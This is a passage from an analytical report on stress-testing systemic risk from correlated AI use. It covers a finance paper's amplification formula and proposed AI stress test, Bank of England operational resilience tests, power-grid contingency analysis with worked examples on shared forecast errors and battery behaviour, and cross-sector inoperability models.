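The formula's denominator, λ′, is a serious weakness because the paper's main text reports no separate estimate of it. The paper puts φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, which multiply to 0.118. λ′ would then have to be about 0.78 to give an *r* of 0.15, and about 0.34 to give an *r* of 0.35. If λ′ were 1, losses would grow by only 13%.

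The meaning of λ′ is also unclear. The paper defines λ as price impact, which is high when a small sale moves the price a lot, but elsewhere describes it as market depth, which is the opposite. In the formula, a lower λ′ increases the damage. That makes sense if λ′ means depth, since a thin market is fragile. If it means price impact, the formula gives the largest multiplier to the markets where sales move prices least. The paper also assumes that price impact rises in a crisis, which would then reduce *r* when the danger is greatest. Until λ′ is clearly defined, the basis for the paper's claim that risk accelerates as more firms adopt AI is uncertain.

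The estimate of φ is no firmer, because Meng and Chen infer it from what investors hold. They compared the portfolios of listed shares that large investment managers in the United States must report every quarter. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 0 for two portfolios with nothing in common and 1 for two with identical proportions. The average rose from 0.089 in the years before late 2016 to 0.100 in the years up to 2022. Meng and Chen treat this convergence as a sign of AI adoption and derive the figure of 70% from it.

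But portfolios can become more alike without any AI. Suppose two funds each hold ten shares in equal amounts and have only one share in common, in a technology company. Their similarity score is 0.1. If that company's share price triples and the others stay the same, the shared holding grows from 10% of each fund to 25%, and the score rises to 0.5 even though neither fund has traded. Large technology companies grew much faster than the rest of the US market in this period, and more money moved into funds that copy an index.

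Meng and Chen controlled for index funds and holdings of the largest companies, and ran several checks for other explanations. In one, they replaced AI with unrelated trends such as blockchain, and the effect largely disappeared. They also compared firms that mention AI in their filings with those that do not. In turbulent quarters, returns became 41% more spread out among the non-AI firms but only 8% more among the AI firms, which is consistent with AI users making the same mistakes in good times and bad. They call their causal evidence suggestive. A firm that mentions AI in a filing may use it to choose shares or only to summarise meetings.

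Quarterly reports also cannot show whether AI systems sell together during a crash. If 50 funds sold a share at 10 am and bought it back at 3 pm, their quarterly holdings would not show the trades. The reports also leave out government and corporate bonds, whose markets most concerned the Bank. The main comparison ends in 2022, before firms could use today's AI agents.

Better data could change the answer considerably. In the paper's simulation of 500 institutions, the share using AI rose from 10% to about 40%, not 70%. With that share and the other quantities unchanged, *r* would be roughly 0.09 to 0.20, and losses would grow by 10% to 25%. β is also uncertain, as the authors acknowledge, because their method cannot separate the effect of AI predictions on the economy from investors' ordinary learning.

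For now, 18% to 54% is best treated as a range to test. A regulator could calculate losses without amplification, then raise them by 18% and by 54%. If the financial system withstands the losses in all three cases, the exact multiplier matters little. If it fails only at 54%, better data on AI trading would be worth paying for.

### The stress test that Meng and Chen propose

The paper also proposes a Macroprudential AI Stress Test. Regulators would give many firms' AI systems the same extreme false signal, measure how similar the systems are, and account for the feedback from falling prices. They would then require firms whose models are highly correlated with others' to hold more capital.

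The false signal is the most useful part because regulators could try it without first agreeing on a value for *r*. For example, they could send 40 firms a realistic but invented report that a large bank had failed to repay a loan, and ask each firm to test its trading system on it in a closed environment. If 35 systems sold bank shares within a minute, the regulators would have direct evidence that the systems behave similarly. But 35 sensible human traders might also sell on that news, so the regulators would need a control, such as a true report of equal severity.

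Regulators would track overall danger with an index equal to φ × ρ × β. The index leaves out λ′, so two markets with the same index could have very different multipliers. With the paper's estimates, the index is 0.118 whether losses grow by 18% or by 54%.

The capital charge would be harder to justify at present. It would depend on a firm's correlation with others, so it could rise because a competitor had copied the firm's choice of model. Extra capital would help the firm absorb losses but would not create buyers during a crash. The paper's simulation is also a reason to test any remedy before imposing it. Limiting reliance on AI reduced volatility by 26%, but a rule that slowed trading made crashes worse, because the fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them.

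### Keeping payments moving

An operational test follows a service through a disruption, hour by hour. Testers choose the service and decide what fails. They count the transactions that would normally arrive, subtract those the fallback can handle, and estimate whom the delay would harm. Then they compare the result with the impact tolerance.

In the earlier example of ten firms, the failure of model P left four with no fraud screening. Suppose each of the four handles 500,000 payments a day and falls back on simple rules, which approve 400,000 and hold 100,000 for checking. Staff at each firm can check 5,000 a day. By the end of the first day, 380,000 payments are waiting across the four firms, including people's wages and the money for house purchases. If one held payment in 200 is fraudulent and the average fraud is £2,000, releasing them unchecked would cost about £3.8 million. That might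 be acceptable for a day, but the cost would rise once criminals noticed that held payments were being released unchecked.

The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2022 test of a retail payments scheme in which the disruption affected the integrity of data. One finding was that firms should plan to reduce the harm from late payments, for example by offering credit, as well as find another way to send them. In the invented case, a bank could extend an overdraft to customers whose wages were delayed. Corrupted data also resembles silent degradation more closely than an outage does, so this older test may be a better model for some AI scenarios than the more recent ones.

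The 2024 cyber stress test, CST24, covered transactions between financial firms. The Bank of England asked providers and users of transaction services to model a suspected cyber-attack on settlement, the stage at which money and assets change hands. Taking part was voluntary. Participants supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. The Bank examined whether the disruption could spread through financial losses, stalled operations or a loss of confidence.

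The findings, published in July 2025, included a call for firms to better understand how their own actions could protect the wider system. They also covered disconnection, in which a firm cuts its link to a partner that may be compromised. Cutting every link may protect that firm but stop payments for many others, so firms need to know which connections they can safely keep. For instance, a bank that suspects a problem with its AI fraud model should be able to disconnect the model while staying connected to the payment system. The Financial Conduct Authority also confirmed how treating customers fairly fits with putting some transactions first to protect financial stability. The four firms would need that guidance to decide which of the 380,000 payments to check first.

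### The cloud test and the frontier-AI test

In April 2026 the Bank of England launched the next test in the series, CORST26, which covers the disruption of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. The scenario matches that of SIMEX26, the sector's rehearsal, and the Bank plans to publish the findings in summer 2027. The Bank invites all the firms that matter most to the financial system to take part in these tests in rotation, but they can decline. Companies outside financial regulation can join as observers and advisers, so an AI provider could explain how it would restore its service and which customers it would serve first.

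CORST26 covers the data centres on which many AI models run, although it is not a test of AI. Participants could learn more from it by marking each lost service that contains an AI model, then considering a second case in which the cloud recovers on time but the model stays offline for another day. A bank whose plans assume that everything returns together would find the flaw before a real outage.

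The Bank confirmed the 2027 frontier-AI scenario in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, according to Business Quarter. Business Quarter also reported that 88% of firms in the regulators' survey expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Since July 2026 the Bank has run a forum where firms with access to advanced models share information with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. The forum discusses defensive uses of AI as well as new threats.

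The scenario's focus on sophisticated cyber incidents fits the FPC's fourth channel. The Bank could also test the third channel, the loss of an AI provider, by adding one event. In this version, attackers would use a widely available model to find flaws in banking software, and the provider would respond by suspending the model for everyone. Banks that use the model to find and repair the same flaws would lose a defence during the attack.

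## Testing a power grid against correlated AI errors

The Bank of England's market-wide test took 17 months, but a grid control room repeats its contingency analysis throughout the day. Its software calculates what would happen if each important line or power station suddenly failed. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, reports in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that such tools typically run every five or ten minutes, and whenever an operator or an event triggers them. When operators test the hours ahead, they start from forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. If AI models supply those forecasts and share an error, the test can show that the grid is safe when it is in danger.

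### Removing one line at a time

If contingency analysis shows that a loss would break a limit, operators act before it happens, for example by lowering output at one power station and raising it at another. They act early because an overloaded line heats up and sags, and its protection may disconnect it. Its power then moves to other lines and may overload those too.

A full calculation finds the voltage at every junction in the network. For a quicker check of the lines, engineers use an outage factor, *d*, which is the share of a lost line's flow that moves to another line. If line A fails, the flow on line B becomes

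$$F_B^{after} = F_B + d \cdot F_A$$

where *F* is the flow on each line before the failure. To find *d*, engineers can send an extra 100 megawatts (MW) from one end of line A to the other in their computer model. Suppose 50 MW travels along A itself, 30 MW along B and 20 MW by other routes. Without A, all 100 MW must use the other routes in the same proportions, so B carries 60 MW and *d* is 0.6. In general,

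$$d = \frac{p_B}{1 - p_A}$$

where *p* is the share that each line carries while both are in service. This method ignores voltage and energy losses, but the factors stay the same however busy the lines are. Engineers need to recalculate them only when the network's layout changes.

Suppose A carries 400 MW, B carries 240 MW and B's limit is 500 MW. If A fails, B carries 240 + 0.6 × 400 = 480 MW, which is safe. But suppose an AI model has underestimated demand across the region, so both lines carry 10% more than forecast. If A fails now, B carries 264 + 0.6 × 440 = 528 MW, which is over its limit. B would reach its limit if both lines carried just over 4% more than forecast.

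Errors in opposite directions would have been harmless. If A carried 10% more than forecast and B 10% less, B would carry 216 + 264 = 480 MW after the failure, as in the original plan.

### Too many combinations to test

An N-1 test checks the loss of each single element, so a grid with 1,000 elements needs 1,000 calculations. Testing every pair would take 499,500 calculations, and testing every group of three about 166 million. At a hundredth of a second per calculation, the single losses would take ten seconds, the pairs 83 minutes, and the groups of three 19 days, by which time the grid would be in a different state.

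Computing time already limits what operators can test. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, uses a related calculation to find a cheap mix of generation that would also withstand failures. The calculation takes so long that ERCOT has to restrict its real-time studies, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

Planners therefore test only some pairs. They start with elements that one event could remove together, such as two lines that meet at one circuit breaker. They can then use outage factors to find pairs whose loss would overload a third line, and run the full calculation on the worst pairs. They also test losses in sequence, assuming operators have time to adjust the grid after the first.

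A forecast error changes the grid's flows before anything fails, so testers can keep the usual list of failures and rerun it from several starting points. Ten patterns of forecast error would take 10,000 calculations, or 100 seconds at the same speed, which is far more practical than testing every pair of failures.

### Where grid operators and traders use AI

ERCOT serves more than 27 million customers and has described its use of machine learning in some detail. Its position in August 2025 was as follows:

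| Use of machine learning | Status at ERCOT |
|---|---|
| Forecasting how full batteries are and how much power large flexible customers will use | In use |
| Finding faulty market prices | In development |
| Warning of weather likely to cause large errors in forecasts of demand, wind and solar power | Proposed |
| Predicting how batteries and customers respond to prices | Proposed |
| Advising operators during emergencies, with language models | Proposed |

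AI has advanced a great deal since then, so some of the proposed uses may now be in service. But ERCOT also gave reasons for slow adoption, including poor data, a shortage of trained staff and the difficulty of explaining a model's results to engineers.

The forecasting tools average the results of seven types of model. If the models were equally accurate and their errors independent, averaging would reduce the typical error by 62%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6 with one another, the reduction would be only 19%.

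Faulty input data can also cause errors in several models at once. ERCOT found that most errors in its market prices came from wrong data fed into its pricing system, and that some could go undetected for more than six months.

Control rooms have some protection from outages at AI companies because the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's grid reliability standards, restricts the use of cloud services for critical grid systems in its cybersecurity standards. ERCOT lists these restrictions among the obstacles to machine learning. The standards neither endorse nor prohibit AI itself, because most of them predate generative AI, as an opinion article on Energy Central points out.

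Traders and forecasting companies have more freedom to use cloud-based AI. A trader might use it to forecast prices, choose bids or decide when to charge a battery. If many traders rely on the same wind forecast, they may all make the same mistake at the same time, and the operator will have to correct it with whatever reserve is left.

Grid operators can measure shared errors more easily than banks can. They learn within hours how much power customers used and how much the wind farms produced, and can check every past forecast against those figures. Next-day demand forecasts for a large grid are often wrong by a few percent, and wind and solar forecasts by more. Besides the average error, a stress tester needs to know how large the errors were on the worst days and whether different forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

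### How forecast errors add up

Suppose a grid has ten regions, each with its own demand forecast. The spread of each forecast's error, measured by its standard deviation σ, is 200 MW. To find the spread of the total error, a tester adds the variance (σ²) of each forecast and then a term for every ordered pair of forecasts. There are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, and each adds ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between two errors:

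$$\text{Variance of total} = n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2 = n\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

If the ten errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is 10 × 200² = 400,000. The spread is the square root of the variance, 632 MW. If ρ is 0.6, the variance is 6.4 times as large and the spread is 1,600 MW.

The operator keeps 1,800 MW of reserve to cover unexpected demand. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the reserve falls short this often:

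| Correlation between errors | Spread of total error | How often 1,800 MW is too little | Reserve needed to cut this to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 632 MW | 0.2% | 1,800 MW |
| 0.1 | 872 MW | 2% | 2,480 MW |
| 0.3 | 1,217 MW | 7% | 3,460 MW |
| 0.6 | 1,600 MW | 13% | 4,550 MW |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes a shortfall about nine times as likely. At 0.6, the grid would run short in more than 1,100 hours a year instead of about 20.

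The correlation of 0.6 is an illustration. It resembles the correlations between language models' errors in an earlier section, but those models were answering general questions, not forecasting electricity demand. Some correlation would exist without AI, because an unexpected cold front raises demand in neighbouring regions whatever software they use. An operator that sets its reserve from past errors in the total forecast has already allowed for such weather.

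If ten regions replace separate forecasting products with one AI model, the correlation between their errors changes, so past errors no longer show how much reserve they need. Suppose the old forecast errors had a spread of 200 MW in each region and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a total spread of 872 MW. The new model cuts each region's spread by 40%, to 120 MW, but raises the correlation to 0.6, so the total spread rises to 960 MW. Each region has a good reason to buy the more accurate model, but the grid becomes slightly less safe. At the new correlation, the model would have to cut each region's spread by more than 45% to make the grid safer.

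A faulty update could do more damage by making every forecast wrong in the same direction. If each regional forecast is 150 MW too low, the total is 1,500 MW too low, which leaves only 300 MW of reserve for ordinary errors. Even if those ordinary errors are independent, the reserve will fall short about 32% of the time.

No single region would find this fault quickly, because a 150 MW error is well within its normal range. A region that checked one forecast a day would need about a week for the average error to stand out. But someone who added up all ten errors would typically see a miss of 1,500 MW on the first day, against a normal spread of 632 MW. Pooling the errors every day would therefore be a simple safeguard, and regions could do it without disclosing how their models work.

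### Data centres that disconnected together

No published case shows a shared AI error causing a large power failure. Two recent events, neither caused by an AI error, show that many devices can react together and surprise a grid operator.

The first incident began at about 7 pm on 10 July 2024 in Virginia, when a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and repeatedly tried to reconnect it, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the line's protection cleared all six correctly. Yet the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

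The data centres had switched to their own backup power. Many had equipment that counted voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, moved the site to backup until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's repeated attempts to reconnect and the data centres' counting rule. This is a clear example of an interaction failure, because each system worked as designed and each design was reasonable alone.

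When demand drops suddenly, power stations briefly produce too much power, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. In 2024 the frequency stayed within a safe range, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that had been supporting it.

The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand in the same area again in February 2025, and much more on 22 July 2026, this time after a single short circuit. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, reported that 2,970 MW of data-centre demand dropped off first. The voltage then rose, which caused another 1,099 MW to drop off within seconds, a second-round effect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, its largest event of this kind. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes; NERC allows 30.

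Many of these buildings may have been running AI models, but the models' answers played no part. No utility had disconnected the buildings. The common dependency was similar settings in their electrical equipment, which a list of grid equipment would not have included. NERC (2026) told its board in April that existing planning studies had not predicted such losses.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report*, published in March 2026 by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concludes that several weaknesses in voltage control combined to cause the blackout. The panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators did not identify AI as a cause.

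Power stations can help to hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. If a station that absorbs reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises. Other stations may then disconnect to protect their equipment, which raises it further. In Spain this happened faster than people could respond:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
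| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

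Many renewable plants could not counter the rise in voltage because their settings tied reactive power to output instead of voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power, even though the voltage was already rising. Some conventional power stations also did less to control the voltage than the rules required. Staff had to connect reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 they had connected only about 58% of the available capacity, and there was no time to connect the rest.

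The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It has an interest in that conclusion because it was responsible for keeping the grid secure. It also said its daily calculations assumed that all power stations would follow the voltage rules. A plan can pass every N-1 test and still be unsafe if such an assumption is wrong for many stations at once.

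The loss in Granada was also small for a country the size of Spain. A contingency list could have included it without revealing the danger, for a reason explained in *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025). Real-time contingency analysis calculates where flows and voltages settle after a loss, and checks voltages on the main transmission network. But some of the protection systems that disconnected plants in Spain measured voltage inside the plants or on the local lines serving them. The usual calculation does not check whether those systems would operate, or what would happen next.

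Albustami and Taha propose a test that predicts which plants would disconnect after each possible event and whether fast controls could prevent the disconnections. It does this by calculating the voltage at every protective device over the short period in which the device could act. In simulations of five test grids, one of which reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, the method found every event that led to a second disconnection within that period. It needs accurate settings for thousands of devices, which operators may not have. When data are missing, the method uses a range of possible values and identifies the plants it cannot show to be safe.

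The same approach would suit AI that controls batteries or flexible demand. Testers would remove a power line from the computer model, work out how the AI systems would respond to the new prices and voltages, then recalculate the power flows.

### Adding joint losses to the list

The events in Virginia have already led NERC to change its advice on contingency lists. It issued a first alert about large electricity users in September 2025 and found from the replies that grid companies generally lacked adequate ways to deal with data centres. On 4 May 2026 it issued its highest-level alert because it had seen losses of demand and large oscillations that developed within seconds and left "little or no room for real-time responses" (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026).

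NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), the text of the May alert, sets out seven actions. One is for planners to identify credible events in which many data centres reduce their demand together, and to add these events to their contingency files. A joint reaction by customers can then be listed alongside line and generator outages. Another is for planners to collect each site's backup-power settings and ask what the site is used for, such as training AI models or mining cryptocurrency.

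Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August 2026, but NERC could not penalise them for ignoring the advice. On 16 July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States, ordered NERC to file mandatory standards (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The first set was due by the end of the year.

The draft standards would apply to computing sites that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The first set of standards will not require data centres to stay connected through brief dips in voltage, but PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027.

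A size threshold applied to each site could miss a dependency that many sites share. If 30 data centres of 40 MW each used the same backup settings, they could remove 1,200 MW of demand from the grid at once, yet the draft standards would cover none of them. Planners would still need to look for groups of smaller sites with the same equipment.

The alert and the draft standards concern the electricity computers use, and would not help an operator whose AI forecast was wrong. But planners could extend the same method to AI errors. When they ask a battery company for its electrical settings, they could also ask which software decides when the batteries charge. Three additions would then cover the main ways AI could affect a grid.

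### A shared forecast error

Testers would group the forecasts by the model and weather data behind them, then shift every forecast in a group by the same percentage and run the full N-1 list again. They might try shifts of 2%, 4% and 6%, with a larger one for extreme weather because forecasting models have fewer past examples of it to learn from.

Stress tests should include errors in both directions. If the model underestimates demand, lines may overload and reserves may run out. If it overestimates demand, lines will carry less power than planned, which tends to raise the voltage. Light loading of transmission lines contributed to the Iberian blackout, so overestimating demand can be dangerous even though it looks cautious.

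Testers can also work backwards to find the smallest shared error that breaks a limit. For lines A and B, it is just over 4%. They would then ask the forecasting company whether a missing weather feed or a faulty update could cause an error that large, and how long it would take to find the error.

If a grid fails this test, the operator can add more reserve, but this is expensive. In the ten-region example, it would need another 2,750 MW to restore its original level of safety at a correlation of 0.6. It could instead buy a second forecast that uses a different model and different weather data, and add reserve only when the two forecasts disagree by more than a set amount. This would not help on days when both were wrong in the same way, so the operator should check its records for such days before it relies on the second forecast.

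### Batteries that respond together

Suppose 40 companies each own a battery that can charge or discharge at 50 MW, and all use the same AI product to trade electricity. The product predicts that prices will jump at 18:00. Until then all the batteries charge, adding 2,000 MW to demand. At 18:00 they all switch to discharging, adding 2,000 MW to supply. The total change is 4,000 MW, slightly more than the drop in demand that PJM experienced in July 2026. Batteries can make this change in about a second, while most power stations need minutes to adjust.

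A mistake about timing could cause a different problem two hours later. If each battery stores enough energy for two hours, all 40 will be empty at 20:00. If demand peaks at 20:30, the operator will be without 2,000 MW it may have expected. Each owner will have followed the market's rules and may have made money.

To test for this, planners would treat all the batteries that use one product as a single element. They would simulate the whole group stopping, charging at full power, or discharging at full power, and check in each case whether the grid stays within its limits if it also loses a line. The first case covers an outage at the AI provider, and the other two cover the product making the same decision for every battery.

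The operator could prevent a sudden swing fairly cheaply by limiting how fast each battery changes its output or by requiring a short random delay. If the 40 batteries spread the change over ten minutes, the grid would have to absorb 400 MW a minute instead of 4,000 MW at once. Neither measure would stop the batteries from being empty at 20:30. To prevent that, the operator needs a forecast of how full they will be, which ERCOT's tool provides for each battery. The forecast should not come from the same AI model that trades the batteries' power, because it may repeat the mistake about the evening peak.

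### Losing a tool during a fault

Grid operators depend most on their software when something has already gone wrong. On 14 August 2003, the alarm system at an Ohio electricity company failed without the operators' knowledge. Lines began to fail about an hour later, and the operators did not realise how serious the problem was until it was too late to contain. For much of that afternoon, the regional organisation that oversaw them also lacked a working tool for analysing the grid. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The software was conventional, but an AI assistant could fail at an equally bad time.

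A simple test is to choose a loss that operators must correct within a fixed time and compare how long they take with and without an AI assistant. Suppose line B can safely stay overloaded for 15 minutes. With the assistant, operators find and carry out a remedy in six minutes. Without it, they need 20, so the grid would fail the test even though it would pass N-1 on paper. These timings have to come from a simulator or an exercise such as GridEx, the North American electricity industry's large rehearsal. Some European operators may find this difficult because, according to EPRI, Europe has no common requirement for simulator training.

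Testers should also leave the tool running but make it give wrong advice. For example, it could recommend reconnecting a line to relieve an overload without warning that this would raise the voltage. In Spain, operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage control on the morning of the blackout, according to a review by EPRI. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for the review, so they had an interest in how it described the grid operator's conduct. Still, with so many actions to carry out, an operator might have little time to check each recommendation.

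In the fastest failures, a working tool would make no difference once the cascade had begun. Albustami and Taha report that the Iberian panel found manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds. Testers should therefore also remove the tool an hour before the fault, while operators still have time to prepare, and check whether the operators can keep the grid within its N-1 limits without it. If they cannot, they need a simpler backup tool that uses separate data, or a rule to reduce flows on the busiest lines as soon as the main tool fails.

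## Tracing a failure from one sector into others

A grid operator's stress test covers supply only up to the customer's meter, so it can estimate that a region would lose 5% of its electricity, but not how many card payments would then fail or how many patients would wait longer for care. To estimate those effects, testers have to trace how the loss of electricity would disrupt other sectors, and some of those disruptions may in turn affect the grid.

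### Routes between sectors

Physical supply is the most familiar route. Hospitals, shops and banks need electricity, so the Iberian blackout of 2025 stopped many services that were otherwise working. Money and information also connect sectors. A hospital with full power can't order supplies if its payments fail, and a grid operator without market data can't tell which power stations are scheduled to run. Haimes, an engineer at the University of Virginia, describes industries as both physically and financially interdependent.

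One supplier's failure can disrupt many organisations that never deal with each other, as the AWS outage of October 2025 did. People's reactions can also spread a failure, and they are the hardest route to predict. If card terminals fail at one bank, customers of other banks may rush to withdraw money and empty the cash machines. Patients who can't reach their doctor may call an ambulance instead.

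### Why a shared AI fault differs from a cascade

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Hacker and colleagues point out that systemic risk in finance has long meant cascading failure, but that AI and large platforms also create common exposures that the traditional definitions do not fully capture. If a bank, a hospital and a grid operator all use the same model and it fails, none of them has caused the others' problems.

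Sectors normally help one another in an emergency. During a power cut, banks can extend credit to people who cannot work, and hospitals outside the area can take patients. A shared AI fault can remove this help because it affects the helpers too. The bank needs its spare staff to check payments, the hospital in the next town is sorting its own referrals by hand, and all the affected organisations are calling the same vendor.

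Timing often distinguishes a cascade from a shared fault. A cascade follows the links between organisations, so a hospital gets into difficulty some time after the substation that feeds it fails. A shared fault hits even unconnected organisations at nearly the same moment. Each of those failures can then start a cascade, so testers need a calculation that includes both shared faults and cascades.

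### The inoperability model

Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, proposed such a calculation. They adapted a model for which the economist Wassily Leontief had won a Nobel Prize. Leontief's model describes how industries depend on one another's products, so economists can use it to forecast how a change in one industry affects the rest. The adapted version follows "inoperability", the share of its normal output that a sector cannot deliver:

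$$x = Ax + c$$

Here *x* lists each sector's total loss and *c* lists the direct losses. Each link in the table *A* gives the loss one sector suffers for every 1% another sector loses.

Suppose a shared AI fault directly costs electricity 5% of its output, payments 10% and hospitals 10%. Electricity loses 0.05 of whatever payments lose. Payments lose 0.4 of electricity's loss, and hospitals lose 0.3 of electricity's and 0.1 of payments'. With *E*, *P* and *H* as the three total losses in percent,

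$$E = 0.05P + 5$$

$$P = 0.4E + 10$$

$$H = 0.3E + 0.1P + 10$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives *E* = 0.02*E* + 5.5, so *E* is 5.5/0.98, or 5.6%. The other equations then give 12.2% for payments and 12.9% for hospitals. With dozens of sectors, a computer solves all the equations at once as $x = (I-A)^{-1}c$, where *I* is the identity matrix.

Testers can also reach the answer in rounds, which makes it easier to see where the losses come from:

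| | Electricity | Payments | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hit | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Added in round 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Added in round 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Added in all later rounds | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Total | 5.6% | 12.2% | 12.9% |

The losses settle at a final figure only if the rounds shrink toward zero. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) expresses this condition by requiring *A* to be "stable". If the links were so strong that each round was larger than the last, the equations would not give a meaningful answer.

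Most of the damage in this example is direct. If the AI fault had hit only electricity, hospitals would have lost 1.7% of their output through the cascade, instead of 12.9%. A test that measured only cascades would miss most of the hospitals' loss.

### Which link matters most

To find out where protection would help most, testers can remove the AI fault from one sector at a time, as if that sector had a working fallback, and solve the equations again.

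| Sector with a working fallback | Electricity's loss | Payments' loss | Hospitals' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 12.2% | 12.9% |
| Electricity | 0.5% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Payments | 5.1% | 2.0% | 11.7% |
| Hospitals | 5.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% |

The hospitals' own fallback reduces hospital losses the most but doesn't help the other sectors. A fallback in electricity prevents only half as much direct loss, but it also reduces losses by 2 percentage points in payments and 1.7 in hospitals. For each point of direct loss it prevents, it saves about 0.76 of a point across the other two sectors, compared with 0.17 for a fallback in payments. A hospital manager and a national government could therefore sensibly decide from the same table to pay for different fallbacks.

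Testers can also cut individual links. Payments would benefit most if their centres had enough batteries to keep running during the power shortfall, which would bring their loss back to 10%. This would barely help hospitals, reducing their loss only to 12.65%. If hospitals instead had enough generators to cut their own link to electricity, their loss would fall to 11.2%, the same as if the grid operator had a fallback for its AI.

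### Weaknesses of the equations

Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, argue that the method is a straightforward application of Leontief's standard model. It therefore has the same central weakness: the links between sectors stay in fixed proportion, however large the shock and however people respond. Haimes and Jiang themselves treated the linear equations as a first approximation to a more general model of risk.

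Fixed links can overstate losses, because a shop that loses its card terminal may take cash and a hospital may buy from another supplier. They can also understate losses. If hospitals usually cope with power cuts by borrowing staff from one another, a shared AI fault that keeps those staff at home makes the hospitals depend more on everything else. Doubling both of the hospitals' links raises their loss from 12.9% to 15.8%.

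*On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model* (Oosterhaven, 2017) concludes that governments should not use the model to decide which industries to protect first. The model leaves out most of the gains that a disaster brings to other businesses, such as the sales a competitor picks up, and tends to overestimate the losses it does cover. One cause of overestimation is double counting. Suppose the three sectors report their total losses after a real outage and a tester enters those totals as direct losses. The equations then add the knock-on losses a second time and give 6.4%, 14.8% and 16.3%.

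The equations also ignore how a disruption is spread over time. They give the same 10% loss whether a tenth of payments fail all day or every payment fails for 2.4 hours, but a shop might manage the second case by asking customers to come back later. The equations have no thresholds either, so in them a hospital with a generator loses a little output as soon as the power dips, when in reality it would lose almost nothing until the fuel ran out.

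For AI, the most serious problem may be the numbers in *A*. The University of Virginia team used figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, according to the university's *The Interdependence of Infrastructures has Big Implications*. Such accounts record what industries buy from one another, which is a poor measure of how much they depend on it. A hospital may spend 1% of its budget on electricity and still be unable to operate without it. The accounts may not list its spending on AI separately.

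Records of AI use are a better source. The invented hospital group in earlier sections can sort 900 referrals a day with its AI tool and 250 by hand, so it would lose 72% of its sorting capacity without the tool, whatever the tool costs. Testers could then add the AI provider to the equations as a fourth sector and link it to every service that uses it. If the provider stopped completely and its links to electricity, payments and hospitals were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, the totals would be the same as before. This would let testers vary the provider's failure without choosing three separate direct hits.

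### Simulations with thresholds and clocks

A network model breaks each sector into parts, such as substations, data centres and hospitals, and records which parts need which others. Testers remove one part, find everything that can no longer work, remove that too, and repeat. In a 2010 paper in *Nature*, Buldyrev and colleagues studied a power network and a communications network that depended on each other, with Italy's 2003 blackout in mind. Much of the system survived unless the initial damage exceeded a critical amount, in which case both networks collapsed abruptly. A model that assumes fixed proportions cannot produce this kind of collapse.

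A time-step simulation adds stocks and delays. Suppose a power cut lasts 30 hours and a hospital's generator has fuel for 24. The hospital works almost normally for the first 24 hours, then has no power for the last six unless a tanker arrives. If the fuel company plans its deliveries with the same AI model that caused the power cut, the tanker may not come. The simulation shows the danger of running out of fuel when deliveries have also failed, which would be lost in an average over the 30 hours.

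Economists have built simulations of this kind for natural disasters. In *Modeling loss-propagation in the global supply network*, Otto, Willner and colleagues (2017) treated each country's industries as agents that trade with one another. They found that indirect losses can grow about as large as direct ones, but warehouse stocks and idle capacity reduce them efficiently. *Quantifying Global Cyclone Losses* (2026) follows production for a year after a storm and separates direct damage from losses that spread through supply chains.

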